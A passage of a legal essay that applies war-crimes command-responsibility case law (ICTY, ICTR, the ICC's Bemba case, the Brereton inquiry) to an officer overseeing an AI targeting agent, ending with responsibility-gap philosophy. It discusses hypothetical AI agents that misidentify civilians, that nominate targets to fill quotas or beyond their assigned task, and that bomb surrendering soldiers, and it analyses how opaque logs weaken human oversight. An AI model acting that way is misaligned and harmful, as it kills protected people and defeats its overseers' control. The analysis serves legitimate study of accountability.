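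The Blaškić trial judges drew further support from the report of an Israeli commission on the 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. The commission had found that Israel's chief of staff should have foreseen the danger of letting Phalangist militiamen into the camps, even though no expert had warned him. The judges concluded that a commander who is diligent and still does not know is not liable, but that one whose ignorance results from negligence in his duties "had reason to know".

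If an overseer never asked for any record of what her agent was doing, the Blaškić trial judges would ask whether a diligent officer would have done so. Under the Čelebići appeal ruling, a court would first look at the information she had. If she had none and was not avoiding the truth on purpose, her neglect would normally be a matter for military discipline.

In Blaškić's appeal, the prosecutors conceded that the trial judges had been wrong to read "should have known" into the statute, but maintained that this made no difference to the verdict. His lawyers argued that international law contains no crime of negligent murder, and that a court could not create one by lowering the knowledge required of a commander. In ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (2004), the appeal judges held that the Čelebići appeal had settled the meaning of "had reason to know", and they corrected the trial judgment.

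### How close the warning must come to the crime

The tribunals still had to decide what a warning must be about and how serious a risk it must reveal. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard* collects the main rulings.

One of them concerned Ignace Bagilishema, a mayor during the Rwandan genocide. In 2002 the appeal judges distinguished between knowing about the general situation in Rwanda and having information that one's own subordinates might commit crimes. Only the second gives a superior reason to know. By analogy, an officer who has only read that AI systems make mistakes does not have reason to know about her own agent's mistakes, but a test report on that agent might give her reason to know.

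Bagilishema's trial judges had also treated criminal negligence as a separate basis for convicting a superior. The appeal judges called it unnecessary and unfair to hold someone responsible on a basis that international criminal law had not clearly defined, and they advised trial judges not to describe superior responsibility in terms of negligence. They said liability should rest on a gross breach of duty, in which the superior deliberately failed to perform his duties or culpably or wilfully disregarded them. They admitted that the line between criminal and disciplinary fault is hard to draw in the abstract.

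The case of Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison in the Bosnian town of Foča, concerned whether a warning of one crime counts as a warning of another. According to ICTY's *Krnojelac Appeals Judgement* (2003), an official summary, the trial judges convicted him as a superior for the beating of prisoners but acquitted him of torture. A beating is legally torture only if the person inflicting it has a prohibited purpose, such as punishing the victim. In paragraph 155 of their judgment, the appeal judges therefore held that information about beatings alone did not give Krnojelac reason to know of torture. The information, however general, also had to alert him to the risk of beatings for a prohibited purpose.

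The judges then found that Krnojelac had reason to know. As the ICTY (2008) recounted in a later case, he had seen a guard beat a prisoner, Ekrem Zeković, apparently as punishment for trying to escape. He also knew that the prisoners were held because they were Muslim, that they were being mistreated, and that his guards frequently interrogated them. Given what he knew, the one beating was alarming enough to require him to inquire further, and the judges convicted him over other acts of torture. The ICTR's appeal judges took a similar approach to genocide in 2014, requiring proof that the superior knew or had reason to know of his subordinates' genocidal intent.

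Paragraph 155 could be very useful to an AI overseer. Reports that an agent's strikes are killing civilians do not necessarily give her reason to know of crimes, because civilian deaths in war are not in themselves crimes. She would need some indication of what makes the attacks unlawful, for instance that the agent nominates people as targets without any evidence that they are fighters.

A superior does not, however, need to be told that what he hears about is a crime. Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the Rwandan radio station RTLM, argued that he could be responsible for its broadcasts only if he knew directly and personally what its journalists were saying. The appeal judges rejected this in 2007. They also thought it irrelevant that neither the information ministry nor anyone else had called the broadcasts criminal at the time. They found that he had reason to know of a significant risk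 that the journalists would incite serious crimes against Tutsi. An overseer of an AI agent presumably could not rely on a supplier's assurance that nothing the agent had done so far was a violation.

In 2008 the ICTY's appeal judges ruled on when knowledge of earlier crimes gives a superior reason to know of later ones. Their test was whether the superior had information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Amir Kubura, a Bosnian army officer tried with General Hadžihasanović, argued that he had known only that his troops had plundered one area in June 1993 and were likely to do it again, and that this was different from knowing about plunder in the town of Vareš that November. The judges answered that knowing of a crime and leaving it unpunished may be enough to warn a superior of similar crimes by the same group, depending on the circumstances. They added that subordinates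 are likely to take a failure to punish as acceptance, if not encouragement, which increases the risk of further crimes.

Later that year, the appeal judges decided how likely the crime must be. General Pavle Strugar's forces had shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in December 1991 during an attack on Srđ, the hill above it. His trial judges found that, before the attack, he had reason to know of "a real and obvious prospect" of unlawful shelling, because his forces had done it before. But they held that he met the "had reason to know" standard only after the attack began, when the risk had become clear and strong. The appeal judges called this an error of law, because notice of a risk is sufficient if it is alarming enough to justify further inquiry.

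### The risk required for giving an order

The phrase "any kind of risk, however low" comes from paragraph 41 of the Blaškić appeal judgment, where the judges were discussing people who order crimes. Some writing on AI cites it for the proposition that a superior is not responsible merely because he knew of such a risk, but the judges turned to superior responsibility only in paragraph 53. They held in paragraph 42 that a person is responsible for ordering a crime only if he is aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone will commit one in carrying out the order. They feared that a lower standard could make every commander who issues an order a criminal, since violations are always possible.

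The mistake makes superior responsibility look harder to prove than it is, though it is understandable because the sentence refers to criminal responsibility for serious violations in general. Strugar's trial judges had required something close to a substantial likelihood before they would say that he had reason to know, and the appeal judges corrected them.

The officer in the invented case both approves strikes and supervises the agent. If approving a strike counts as ordering it, a 5% chance that the target is a civilian seems well short of a substantial likelihood, at least for any single strike. Over 120 approvals, though, she should expect about six such mistakes, and a prosecutor might argue that the shift should be judged as a whole. As a superior, she might be on notice from the 5% alone, since the tribunals never set a minimum probability for notice.

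### What the officer might have had in front of her

Suppose a court accepts that the agent is the officer's subordinate and that the strike on the family was a crime, both of which are open to dispute. Even without any log or alert, she has the test results. A known error rate resembles the Čelebići judges' examples of information about badly trained or drunken soldiers, because it is general but concerns her own subordinate. Her best answer, based on Krnojelac, is that the tests warned her only of mistakes, and striking a civilian whom everyone honestly and reasonably took for a fighter is not usually a war crime. Whether she had reason to know of anything worse depends on what other information she had.

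She might, for example, have had a log in plain English that nobody opened. It recorded that children slept in the house, and that the agent had found no sign of a fighter there but had nominated the house to fill a quota. Such an entry points to what would make the attack unlawful, and under the Čelebići ruling it makes no difference that she never read it.

She could cite the 2006 trial judgment against Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander. The judges, quoted in Case Matrix Network's digest of the case law, required "factual awareness" of the information that should have prompted further inquiry. They feared that without this requirement the test would become purely objective and could turn into strict liability. Their concern is reasonable, but trial judges could not overrule the appeal judges. Another trial chamber, in the case of the Serbian politician Nikola Šainović, repeated that the information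 only had to be available.

The officer has a stronger argument in her own situation, which the Čelebići judges said a court must consider. If each of the 120 nominations came with 30 pages of log, she had 3,600 pages to read in a single shift. A twelve-hour shift would give her six minutes per nomination, including the time to decide. Unlike a general, she had no staff to read them for her. Arguably, a document is not available to someone who has no time to open it, but that argument does not help the superiors who set the pace and could have had the logs read afterwards.

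When the log appeared also matters. Superiors have a duty to prevent a crime once they know or have reason to know that it is coming, but their duty to punish arises only after it has happened. Information relevant to one duty may therefore be irrelevant to the other, as the Hadžihasanović judges pointed out in a passage that IRMCT reproduces. If the log appeared only after the strike, the officer could not have used it to save the family. It might still oblige her to report what had happened, and it could be a warning about the next strike.

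### A log that nobody could interpret

Now suppose that the log contains only long columns of numbers that no expert can interpret, and that the officer had it on her screen before the strike. The case law offers arguments both for and against saying that she therefore had information.

Her lawyer would begin with the 1977 treaty, which the tribunals used to interpret their own statutes. It requires information that "should have enabled" a superior to conclude that there was a crime or, in the French text, information that simply enabled him to. The Čelebići judges noted that two commentaries prefer the French text and consider it broader. Under either wording, the lawyer would say, someone must be able to draw a conclusion from the information, and no one can draw any from these numbers. The judges' own examples, such as drunkenness and poor training, were all things an ordinary officer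 would understand.

Before opening the log, the officer thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the nomination is wrong. If she cannot distinguish the log of a good nomination from the log of a bad one, the chance is still one in twenty after she has looked, so the log gives her no more reason to worry about this house than about any other. Convicting her because of the log would in effect punish her for working without a usable monitoring system, which the Čelebići judges normally left to military discipline. The Šainović trial judges likewise said that the duty to investigate begins only when warning information becomes available.

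The prosecutor would reply that this requires the information to show too much. For the Čelebići judges, it did not have to reveal a crime by itself. It only had to show that the superior needed to investigate further, and a log that its supervisor cannot read is surely enough to show that. The prosecutor could also cite the rule from the Hostages case, which Blaškić's trial judges quoted, that a commander must ask for more when a report is inadequate. The trial judges in Kvočka, a case about the Omarska prison camp, said that even "the absence of information" may suggest a need to inquire. For example, a camp commander who suddenly stops receiving reports from one building ought to go and see why.

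The prosecutor would also argue that the officer cannot excuse herself by saying she would have learned nothing from an inquiry. Strugar's trial judges doubted that more investigation before the attack would have put him in a better position. The appeal judges acknowledged this but held that his knowledge of the risk was enough. A superior who cannot find out more can take other measures, and the officer could have refused to approve nominations she could not check.

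The prosecutor's case is strong if the officer cannot read the log but others can. A report in a foreign language is available to a commander who has an interpreter, and a technical log is arguably available to an officer who can call the supplier's engineers. If she suspected something and chose not to call them, a court might presume that she knew what they would have told her. The case is also fairly strong if the logs used to be readable and then stopped making sense, since that change is itself a reason to ask what has gone wrong.

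The case against the officer is much weaker if nobody has ever been able to interpret any of this agent's logs. She then learns from the log only that she does not understand the agent, which she already knew, and nothing in it suggests that the agent is committing crimes. The missing reports in Kvočka would be alarming because reports normally arrive, and in Strugar the troops' earlier shelling gave their commander a definite reason for concern. The Hostages rule supports a duty to demand better reports, but the Čelebići judges would not convict a superior of his subordinates' crimes merely for neglecting a duty to keep himself informed. The defence seems to have the better argument under the tribunals' case law, although none of these rulings concerned information that no one could understand.

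If that is right, an officer who can be guilty because of a readable log she never opened may be protected if the log is unreadable. An army that wanted to shield its officers from prosecution would therefore have a reason to buy the less transparent system. The rule on deliberate avoidance might apply to a commander who chose the system for that purpose, but prosecutors would have to prove the purpose. The Rome Statute's "should have known" test, as lawyers usually read it, would give them a stronger basis for a case.

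### A dismissed alert and a report of an earlier error

In another version, an automatic alert appears beside the nomination, warning that civilians may be in the house. The officer closes it and approves the strike. She cannot say that the information was unavailable, and because she saw it, she had reason to know even under the stricter Orić test. She also cannot defend herself by saying that such alerts are often wrong. In Krnojelac, the appeal judges said that the prisoners' reports to him had to be alarming enough to require an inquiry, but did not have to be true.

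But alerts can be so common that each one gives little warning. Suppose six of the 120 nominations are wrong and the system always flags those six. If it flags 100 nominations in all, an alert raises the chance of a mistake only from 5% to 6%. If it flags twelve, an alert raises the chance to 50%, and ignoring it would be much harder to justify. Experiments on how people respond to alerts are relevant to what a court can reasonably expect of an officer, but the tribunals' test already allows a court to treat the two cases differently.

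The wording of the alert also matters. "Low confidence" might mean many things, including a poor camera image, and under Krnojelac it may be too remote from any crime. "Possible children" points much more directly to a possible crime. If the officer checked the video in response and saw no sign of children, she did inquire, and the question is then whether the check was a reasonable measure in the time she had.

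The remaining possibility is a report of an earlier error. Two weeks before the strike, the officer read that the agent had mistaken a farmer carrying a pipe for a man with a rocket launcher. Under the Hadžihasanović ruling, a past incident can be enough to put a superior on notice, depending on the circumstances. One mistake may add little to what the officer knew from the tests, because a 5% error rate would lead her to expect about ten mistakes if the agent had made 200 nominations by then. The report is a stronger warning if it identifies a cause likely to recur, and stronger still if the family's house was near a building site where people carried pipes.

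The judges' reasoning about unpunished crimes does not fully apply to software. Soldiers may take silence as permission, but an agent is not emboldened because nobody reprimanded it. However, an earlier error can be a better warning about an agent than about a soldier, because an uncorrected agent is liable to repeat the error whenever similar conditions arise, while a soldier may be more careful after a terrible mistake. If the supplier has since replaced the model, though, the officer can argue that the report concerned a different subordinate.

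She can also argue that the tribunals were dealing with earlier crimes, whereas the farmer's death may have been an accident. That argument gets weaker with each report. If she knows that her agent confuses pipes with rocket launchers and keeps approving such targets without looking at them, she can hardly call the next death an honest mistake. By then a prosecutor might not need superior responsibility, because he could accuse her of taking part in an unlawful attack herself.

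## The Rome Statute and the Bemba case, 1998 to 2018

The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals would not convict a superior merely for failing to find out what his subordinates were doing. Article 28 of the 1998 Rome Statute sets a stricter standard for military commanders and a more lenient one for all other superiors. The leading case on Article 28 at the International Criminal Court (ICC) concerned Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whom the court convicted in 2016 and acquitted in 2018.

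### Officers and civilian managers

Article 28(a), reproduced in International Law Reports' *Prosecutor v. Bemba*, makes military commanders and people "effectively acting" as commanders responsible for crimes that forces under their effective control commit "as a result of" the commander's failure to control those forces properly. Article 28(b) applies similar terms to other superiors, with two differences.

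| What the prosecutor must prove | Military commander | Other superior |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes | She knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes |
| Connection with her work | Nothing beyond control of the forces | The crimes concerned activities within her effective responsibility and control |
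| Measures | She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to submit the matter to the competent authorities | The same |

Levine, in *The Doctrine of Command Responsibility and Its Application to Superior Civilian Leadership*, calls Article 28 unique in setting different mental standards for military commanders and civilian superiors. ICC judges later explained that the drafters deliberately held commanders to a stricter standard because of the kind of responsibility they have.

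Suppose a contractor's civilian manager, rather than an officer, supervises the AI agent in the invented case, and she never opens the plain-English log showing that children slept in the house. A court could ask an officer why she had not read it, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the manager consciously disregarded the information, which is hard if she had no idea what the log contained. Neither the agent's 5% error rate nor a log that no expert can interpret clearly indicates a crime. Opacity is therefore close to a complete defence for a civilian unless she has some other warning, such as repeated reports of civilian deaths. She might also dispute that the crime was connected with her work if the agent strayed from its task, for instance by nominating targets when it was meant to plan supply routes.

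Her job title would not settle which rule applies. The ICC judges counted as commanders people who control forces through a chain of command without a formal appointment, and they said that a leader of only a few soldiers can be a commander. A civilian official who runs strikes in practice might therefore come under the stricter rule, and the officer's junior rank would not exempt her from it, though lawyers dispute whether "forces" can include software. Both rules cover only crimes the ICC can try, such as war crimes, so neither would apply to a bank manager whose AI agents defraud customers.

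### An active duty to find out

Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a political party with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion. Prosecutors alleged that the troops murdered, raped and pillaged until they withdrew in March 2003. The prosecutors first accused Bemba of committing these crimes jointly with others. In the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), the pre-trial judges held that this charge required proof that he had been virtually certain the crimes would follow. They did not think his troops' behaviour on earlier missions proved that, and sent him to trial as a commander instead.

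The judges also interpreted "should have known" as a form of negligence (ICC, 2009). Under this standard, a commander has an active duty to take the measures needed to learn what his troops are doing, and to inquire regardless of whether information about crimes is available at the time.

International Justice Monitor (2010), a website that followed the trial, predicted that Bemba's lawyers would argue that he had met his duty to know by receiving regular reports, and that these reports left out the alleged crimes. An overseer could make the same argument about a screen that shows how many nominations an agent has made and how quickly. Under the 2009 reading, a court would ask whether a careful commander would have noticed what was missing.

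A critic writing for International Justice Monitor objected that the pre-trial judges had relied on a passage of the Blaškić trial judgment without noting that appeal judges had rejected it. This was a serious omission, but it does not show that their reading was wrong, because the Rome Statute, unlike the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute, says "should have known". A greater difficulty is that the pre-trial judges then suggested signs that a commander should have known, and took them from the tribunals' case law. One sign was general information that was enough to justify further inquiry, so a court could follow their guidance and still require some kind of warning.

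The Bemba trial did not resolve this. The pre-trial judges had concluded that Bemba actually knew of the crimes. In 2012 the trial judges said they might apply "should have known" instead, but refused to tell the defence exactly what he should have known and when. They convicted him in March 2016 on the basis of actual knowledge and later sentenced him to 18 years. His lawyers complained in *Prosecutor v Jean Pierre Bemba Gombo Appellant Brief* (2016) that the trial judges had confused the two standards, but the appeals judges decided the case on other issues. ICC judges have since relied on Article 28(b) in arrest warrants, including those for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu in 2024. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect is responsible, so it does not test the standard as a trial would.

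Two of the appeal judges, Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison, discussed "should have known" in a separate opinion, ICC (2018). They compared a commander who knows of crimes to a doctor who has diagnosed a disease, and one who should have known to a doctor who has seen symptoms but not yet diagnosed the disease. They thought the second commander is at fault for failing to monitor his subordinates. To decide whether he is guilty, they would ask what information he had, when he had it and what he did with it. He might follow it up properly and still not learn of the crime.

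They also thought "should have known" suited a commander who is aware that "something is going on" but lacks reliable information about what, when or who. That describes many overseers of opaque agents fairly well. But the doctor has at least seen symptoms, so their approach is closer to the tribunals' than the 2009 reading is.

The difference matters if the officer has a log that nobody can interpret. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison might not regard a screen of meaningless numbers as a symptom. On the 2009 reading, the prosecutor need not show that the officer had any warning from the log. He could argue that a careful officer would have checked the agent another way, perhaps by comparing its earlier nominations with footage of the strikes. If no reasonable check would have revealed a problem, it is hard to say that she should have known. An army would therefore gain much less from buying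 an unreadable system than under the tribunals' rule, although it could still benefit when a crime could not have been detected in advance.

### Why the appeal judges acquitted Bemba

The ICC's appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two on 8 June 2018. In *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the majority held that many of the crimes were outside the charges, which left one murder, the rape of twenty people and five acts of pillage. For these, the majority ruled that the trial judges had not properly established that he failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures".

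Bemba had set up an inquiry, spoken to his troops and written to the UN's representative in the country, and the MLC had held a court-martial. The trial judges considered these measures too limited and thought he was mainly protecting the MLC's image. The prosecutor called the inquiry "grossly inadequate" because it did not question suspects about murder or pursue reports of rape.

According to the majority, a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, despite the word "all". He may weigh benefits against drawbacks and choose the least disruptive measure he can reasonably expect to work. To convict him, a court has to identify specific measures that were available to him and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. It cannot just compare the crimes with a list of things he might have done. The accused must also have notice of the measures he is said to have failed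 to take. The trial judges had said Bemba should have moved his troops away from civilians, but the charges did not mention this.

The majority added that a commander's measures are not inadequate merely because he wanted to protect his troops' reputation, though he must act in good faith. He is to blame for the failings of an independent inquiry only if they were serious, he knew about them and he had the power to correct them. The majority also said the trial judges should have estimated the number of crimes, because measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might be adequate for 20.

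The most controversial passages concern Bemba's distance from his troops. The majority faulted the trial judges for paying too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country, where his investigators needed local help. Amann, in *In Bemba, Command Responsibility Doctrine Ordered to Stand Down*, argues that this reasoning comes close to excusing a commander who keeps away from the battlefield. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* accepts that distance can be relevant, but objects that the majority never properly explained what distance had prevented Bemba from doing.

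The ruling probably did not create a separate rule for remote commanders. In *Concurring Separate Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji* (2018), a member of the majority denied that distance alone would protect a commander. In the same online debate as Amann, the legal scholar Miles Jackson pointed out that distance can make it harder to secure evidence but easier to raise money and political support for an inquiry, so a court has to consider each measure separately. Michael Newton, who had represented Bemba at the appeal hearing, defended the acquittal in that debate. He said the trial judges had treated Bemba's continuing contact with his troops as evidence of control, and that this would encourage other commanders to cut contact.

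Jackson's approach is useful for an overseer who sits next to the machine but cannot follow its reasoning. Such an overseer may be unable to find the fault in an agent or judge whether the supplier has fixed it, but she can stop the agent as easily as an expert can.

The dissenting judges, Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański, would have upheld the conviction. According to the summary of their opinion in International Law Reports, they thought the majority should have asked whether a reasonable trial court could have reached the same findings, but had instead overturned findings merely because it doubted them. Sadat (2019), in *Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo*, writes that the judges' opinions left "considerable confusion" about ICC law. Amann also finds the language of costs and benefits ill-suited to protecting civilians.

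The majority reasonably demanded that a court say exactly what a commander should have done, but it was much less exact about the obstacles that supposedly excused Bemba. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* finds serious problems in how the trial judges treated the measures as well.

Van den Wyngaert and Morrison also thought that the main duty to prevent crimes falls on the immediate commander. In their view, senior commanders may generally rely on junior ones to control their troops, but must make sure they are capable of it. In the invented case, the officer is the agent's immediate supervisor, so this reasoning puts the main burden on the person who understands least. Her commander would still have to make sure she was capable of supervising it. If nobody could properly check 120 nominations in a shift, he would have to change the task, because replacing her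 with another officer would achieve nothing.

### Whether the failure must have caused the crime

The words "as a result of" suggest that the commander's failure must have helped to cause the crimes. The 2009 judges agreed, but only for the duty to prevent, since a failure to punish cannot cause a crime that has already happened. They required proof that the commander's failure had increased the risk of the crimes, but not that the crimes would otherwise not have occurred. *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner* (2016) developed a similar theory at trial, and the two dissenters accepted it on appeal.

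Van den Wyngaert and Morrison disagreed, arguing that if causation were required, a commander who failed to report a single crime, or the first in a series, could never be responsible for it. They accepted that impunity can encourage later crimes, but thought a prosecutor would have to show that it had influenced the later offenders. The appeal judges were divided, so the judgment did not decide whether causation is required.

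Which view a court takes matters a great deal for the officer. Suppose she could have checked a random 20 of the 120 nominations against video, and that a check would have exposed any mistake. She would have had a one-in-six chance of checking the one that killed the family. A prosecutor could prove that her failure to check increased the risk, but not that checking would have saved them. If he instead accused her of failing to demand an explanation that nobody could have given, he could not prove that this failure increased the risk.

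Failing to report an unlawful strike could also increase the risk of another, because nobody will repair the agent unless someone reports the problem.

### What an overseer can do without understanding

The 2009 judges' examples of measures to prevent crimes included training forces in the law of war, obtaining reports that operations were lawful, issuing orders to correct bad practices and disciplining offenders. An overseer could likewise ask for tests of the agent and for reports on who was hit. She can also pause the agent, narrow its task or report her doubts to her superiors.

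Pausing the agent requires the least understanding. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison wrote that it is virtually impossible to design meaningful measures without knowing what one is trying to prevent. Their argument is stronger for a general who has heard only vague rumours about thousands of soldiers than for the officer, because pausing the agent prevents any crime it might be about to commit. But a pause may leave her own side's troops without support, and the Bemba majority would let her take that into account.

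A narrower measure may therefore be more reasonable. If six of the 120 nominations are wrong and the system flags those six along with six good ones, she can hold back the twelve and approve the rest. That would stop every mistake and delay only six valid strikes. If the system flags 100, holding them all back is almost the same as a pause. She might also refuse all nominations of houses if earlier strikes show that the agent's mistakes are concentrated among them. She can learn this from the results without understanding any of the agent's reasoning.

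The officer can ask for tests, but she probably cannot get them during a shift. Her superiors could have ordered them before giving her the agent. She can usually report problems to her superiors, and the Bemba case suggests that reporting can help an accused person. Among other errors, the majority found that the trial judges had ignored Bemba's claim that he had written to the Central African prime minister to request an international inquiry. But a report would not protect the officer if she kept approving strikes that she should have known were crimes. The 2009 judges held that a commander who fails to prevent crimes cannot make up for it by reporting them afterwards.

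Under Article 28, she would not be guilty simply because she used none of these measures. The prosecutor would also have to prove everything else the article requires, beginning with an underlying crime. If he proved all that, her failure to act would probably complete the case, provided the charges named a measure she could have taken.

A court might conclude that the 5% error rate alone required testing and clear rules for using the agent, but did not require the officer to stop it. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, discussing actual knowledge, said that every military operation carries a general risk of crimes, and that this risk calls only for general measures such as instilling discipline. A series of similar unlawful strikes would go beyond that general risk.

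### Australian commanders in Afghanistan

An Australian inquiry into killings by special forces in Afghanistan shows how much responsibility a superior can avoid when subordinates file false reports. Extracts in the ICRC's *Australia/Afghanistan, Inquiry into the Conduct of Australian Defence Forces* describe patrol commanders directing junior soldiers to kill prisoners. Soldiers then planted items, known as "throwdowns", with the bodies and invented cover stories for the official reports. The inquiry recommended that police investigate 36 matters involving 19 individuals.

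According to the Australian Department of Defence (2023), the Brereton inquiry found that commanders did not know of the alleged crimes, were not recklessly indifferent to them and did not fail to take reasonable steps to discover them. It still held the commanders morally responsible and recommended a review of honours. O'Sullivan (2024), in *Command Responsibility in the Brereton Report*, notes that the inquiry cleared everyone above patrol level of criminal responsibility. She thinks its standard may comply with international law but does not strike the best balance between fairness to the accused and deterrence. The Australia Institute's *War Crimes* rejects the idea that no one knew.

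The inquiry is an imperfect guide to Article 28, because Australia's criminal code requires recklessness where the Rome Statute's standard is "should have known". But the finding about reasonable steps suggests that the commanders might have avoided liability under a negligence standard too. An overseer could make a similar defence if an AI agent's stated reasoning was clear but false, at least until she had grounds to distrust it.

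In the Lieber Institute's *"Reason to Know" in the Law of Command Responsibility*, Fellmeth and Crawford write that nearly all jurists separate commanders who endorse crimes from those who merely supervise badly. They think this distinction oversimplifies how people communicate in armies. Their 2022 article, *Reason to know in the international law of command responsibility*, uses psychological research to explain how a commander can signal that he will tolerate war crimes without ordering any.

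Something similar could happen where people supervise AI. A commander might question every pause and praise officers who approve many strikes, without ever telling anyone to skip the checks. The officers would understand what he wanted, even though the agent would not.

Fellmeth and Crawford also complain that international law absolves commanders who fail to train their subordinates properly, which they see as a missed chance to deter war crimes. If they are right, a superior who gave the officer her job without teaching her what the agent's mistakes look like would not be criminally responsible for the strike on that ground alone.

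## The responsibility gap and meaningful human control, 2004 to 2021

In the cases described so far, soldiers or guards had chosen to commit the crimes, and the courts asked whether a superior should also answer for them. When a machine does the harm, there may be nobody who chose to commit a crime. Philosophers were writing about this problem by 2004, and from 2013 campaigners and diplomats tried to prevent it by asking that people keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. They disagreed about how much the person in control has to understand.

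### How learning machines escape control

People normally divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its operator. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), uses the operating manual to decide which of them is responsible. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

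Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down when machines learn:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
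3. For some of what it does, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He calls the result a responsibility gap. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The mistake also does not show that the lift was defective, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

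Matthias also describes what is now called opacity, and thinks it especially important that nobody can look inside a neural network to see what it has not learned. He rejects having an expert check every output, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. But a machine can be useful even when experts are available. Armies have people who can check targets, and they use AI because it is faster than those people, who may therefore have no time to check its output.

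The step from the second premise to the third is the weakest. An operator who cannot predict a machine's individual actions may still know how often it goes wrong. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote, arguing that a statistic does not guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible for one. But people are often responsible for risks they could estimate only roughly, as a driver is when he speeds past a school. The argument is also weaker for an AI agent that stops learning before it is deployed, because others can test the same system its overseer will use, even if she cannot follow its reasoning.

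### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI identified its targets correctly, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is an AI.

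Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without meeting this condition treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

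He then considers who that person might be. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on that risk, and the more the machine acts on its own experience, the less its programmers control it. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commander ordered the machine into battle, but her orders only influenced what it did there, so blaming her becomes unfair once the machine is autonomous enough. The last candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow thinks a court can punish only something that can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy. A machine like that would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, nonetheless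 argues for punishing robots.

Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them but are too young to be blamed. He concludes that it would be unethical to send such machines to war, because holding nobody responsible would wrong the dead and holding the commander responsible would wrong her.

Sparrow thinks a rule that a human must approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to abandon such rules because people are slow and enemies can jam the links to them. He adds that approval may not be enough even where the rule survives. A fighter pilot might decide whether to shoot by looking at an AI's icons, which mark each aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icons are wrong. The officer in the invented case is in much the same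 position.

### Accepting a known risk

Sparrow considers the obvious reply that a commander who knows a weapon may go wrong accepts that risk when she uses it. Artillery shells sometimes land off target, for example, and the officer who ordered them fired remains responsible. He agrees that this reasoning works for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but says that a machine that really chooses its own targets is more than that. He admits that the nature of this freedom "must remain somewhat mysterious", although his argument depends on it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* makes the stronger criticism that arguments like his assume an incoherent picture of the weapons.

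For an agent like the officer's, the reply about risk seems right. She knew that the agent mistakes a civilian for a fighter in 5% of its nominations, and she accepted that risk 120 times. But her responsibility is for taking the risk, and whether that was wrong depends on what the strikes could achieve and what she could have done to reduce the danger. An artillery officer who accepts the normal spread of his shells commits no crime merely because one of them kills a civilian. If the reply is right, she must justify her decision, and she may be able to.

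It also covers only the risks she knew about. If the agent began nominating soldiers who had surrendered, the officer could fairly say that she had accepted only a rate of mistaken identity.

Other replies look beyond the commander who gave the order. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. This is a fair description of armies, but a prosecutor still has to prove the guilt of each person charged. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. A minister might reasonably promise to resign or compensate victims on those terms, but the promise could not make her guilty of a crime, because a criminal court would still ask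 what she knew and intended.

Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022), asks why anyone finds the gap so troubling. Jenks compares a crewed aircraft and an AI-controlled one that each mistake a school for a command post. The law already tolerates some human errors of this kind without finding anyone guilty. Likewise, nobody would be criminally liable for the first such AI error if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Jenks has a good point about honest mistakes, but it does not answer Sparrow, whose machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

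### Where "meaningful human control" came from

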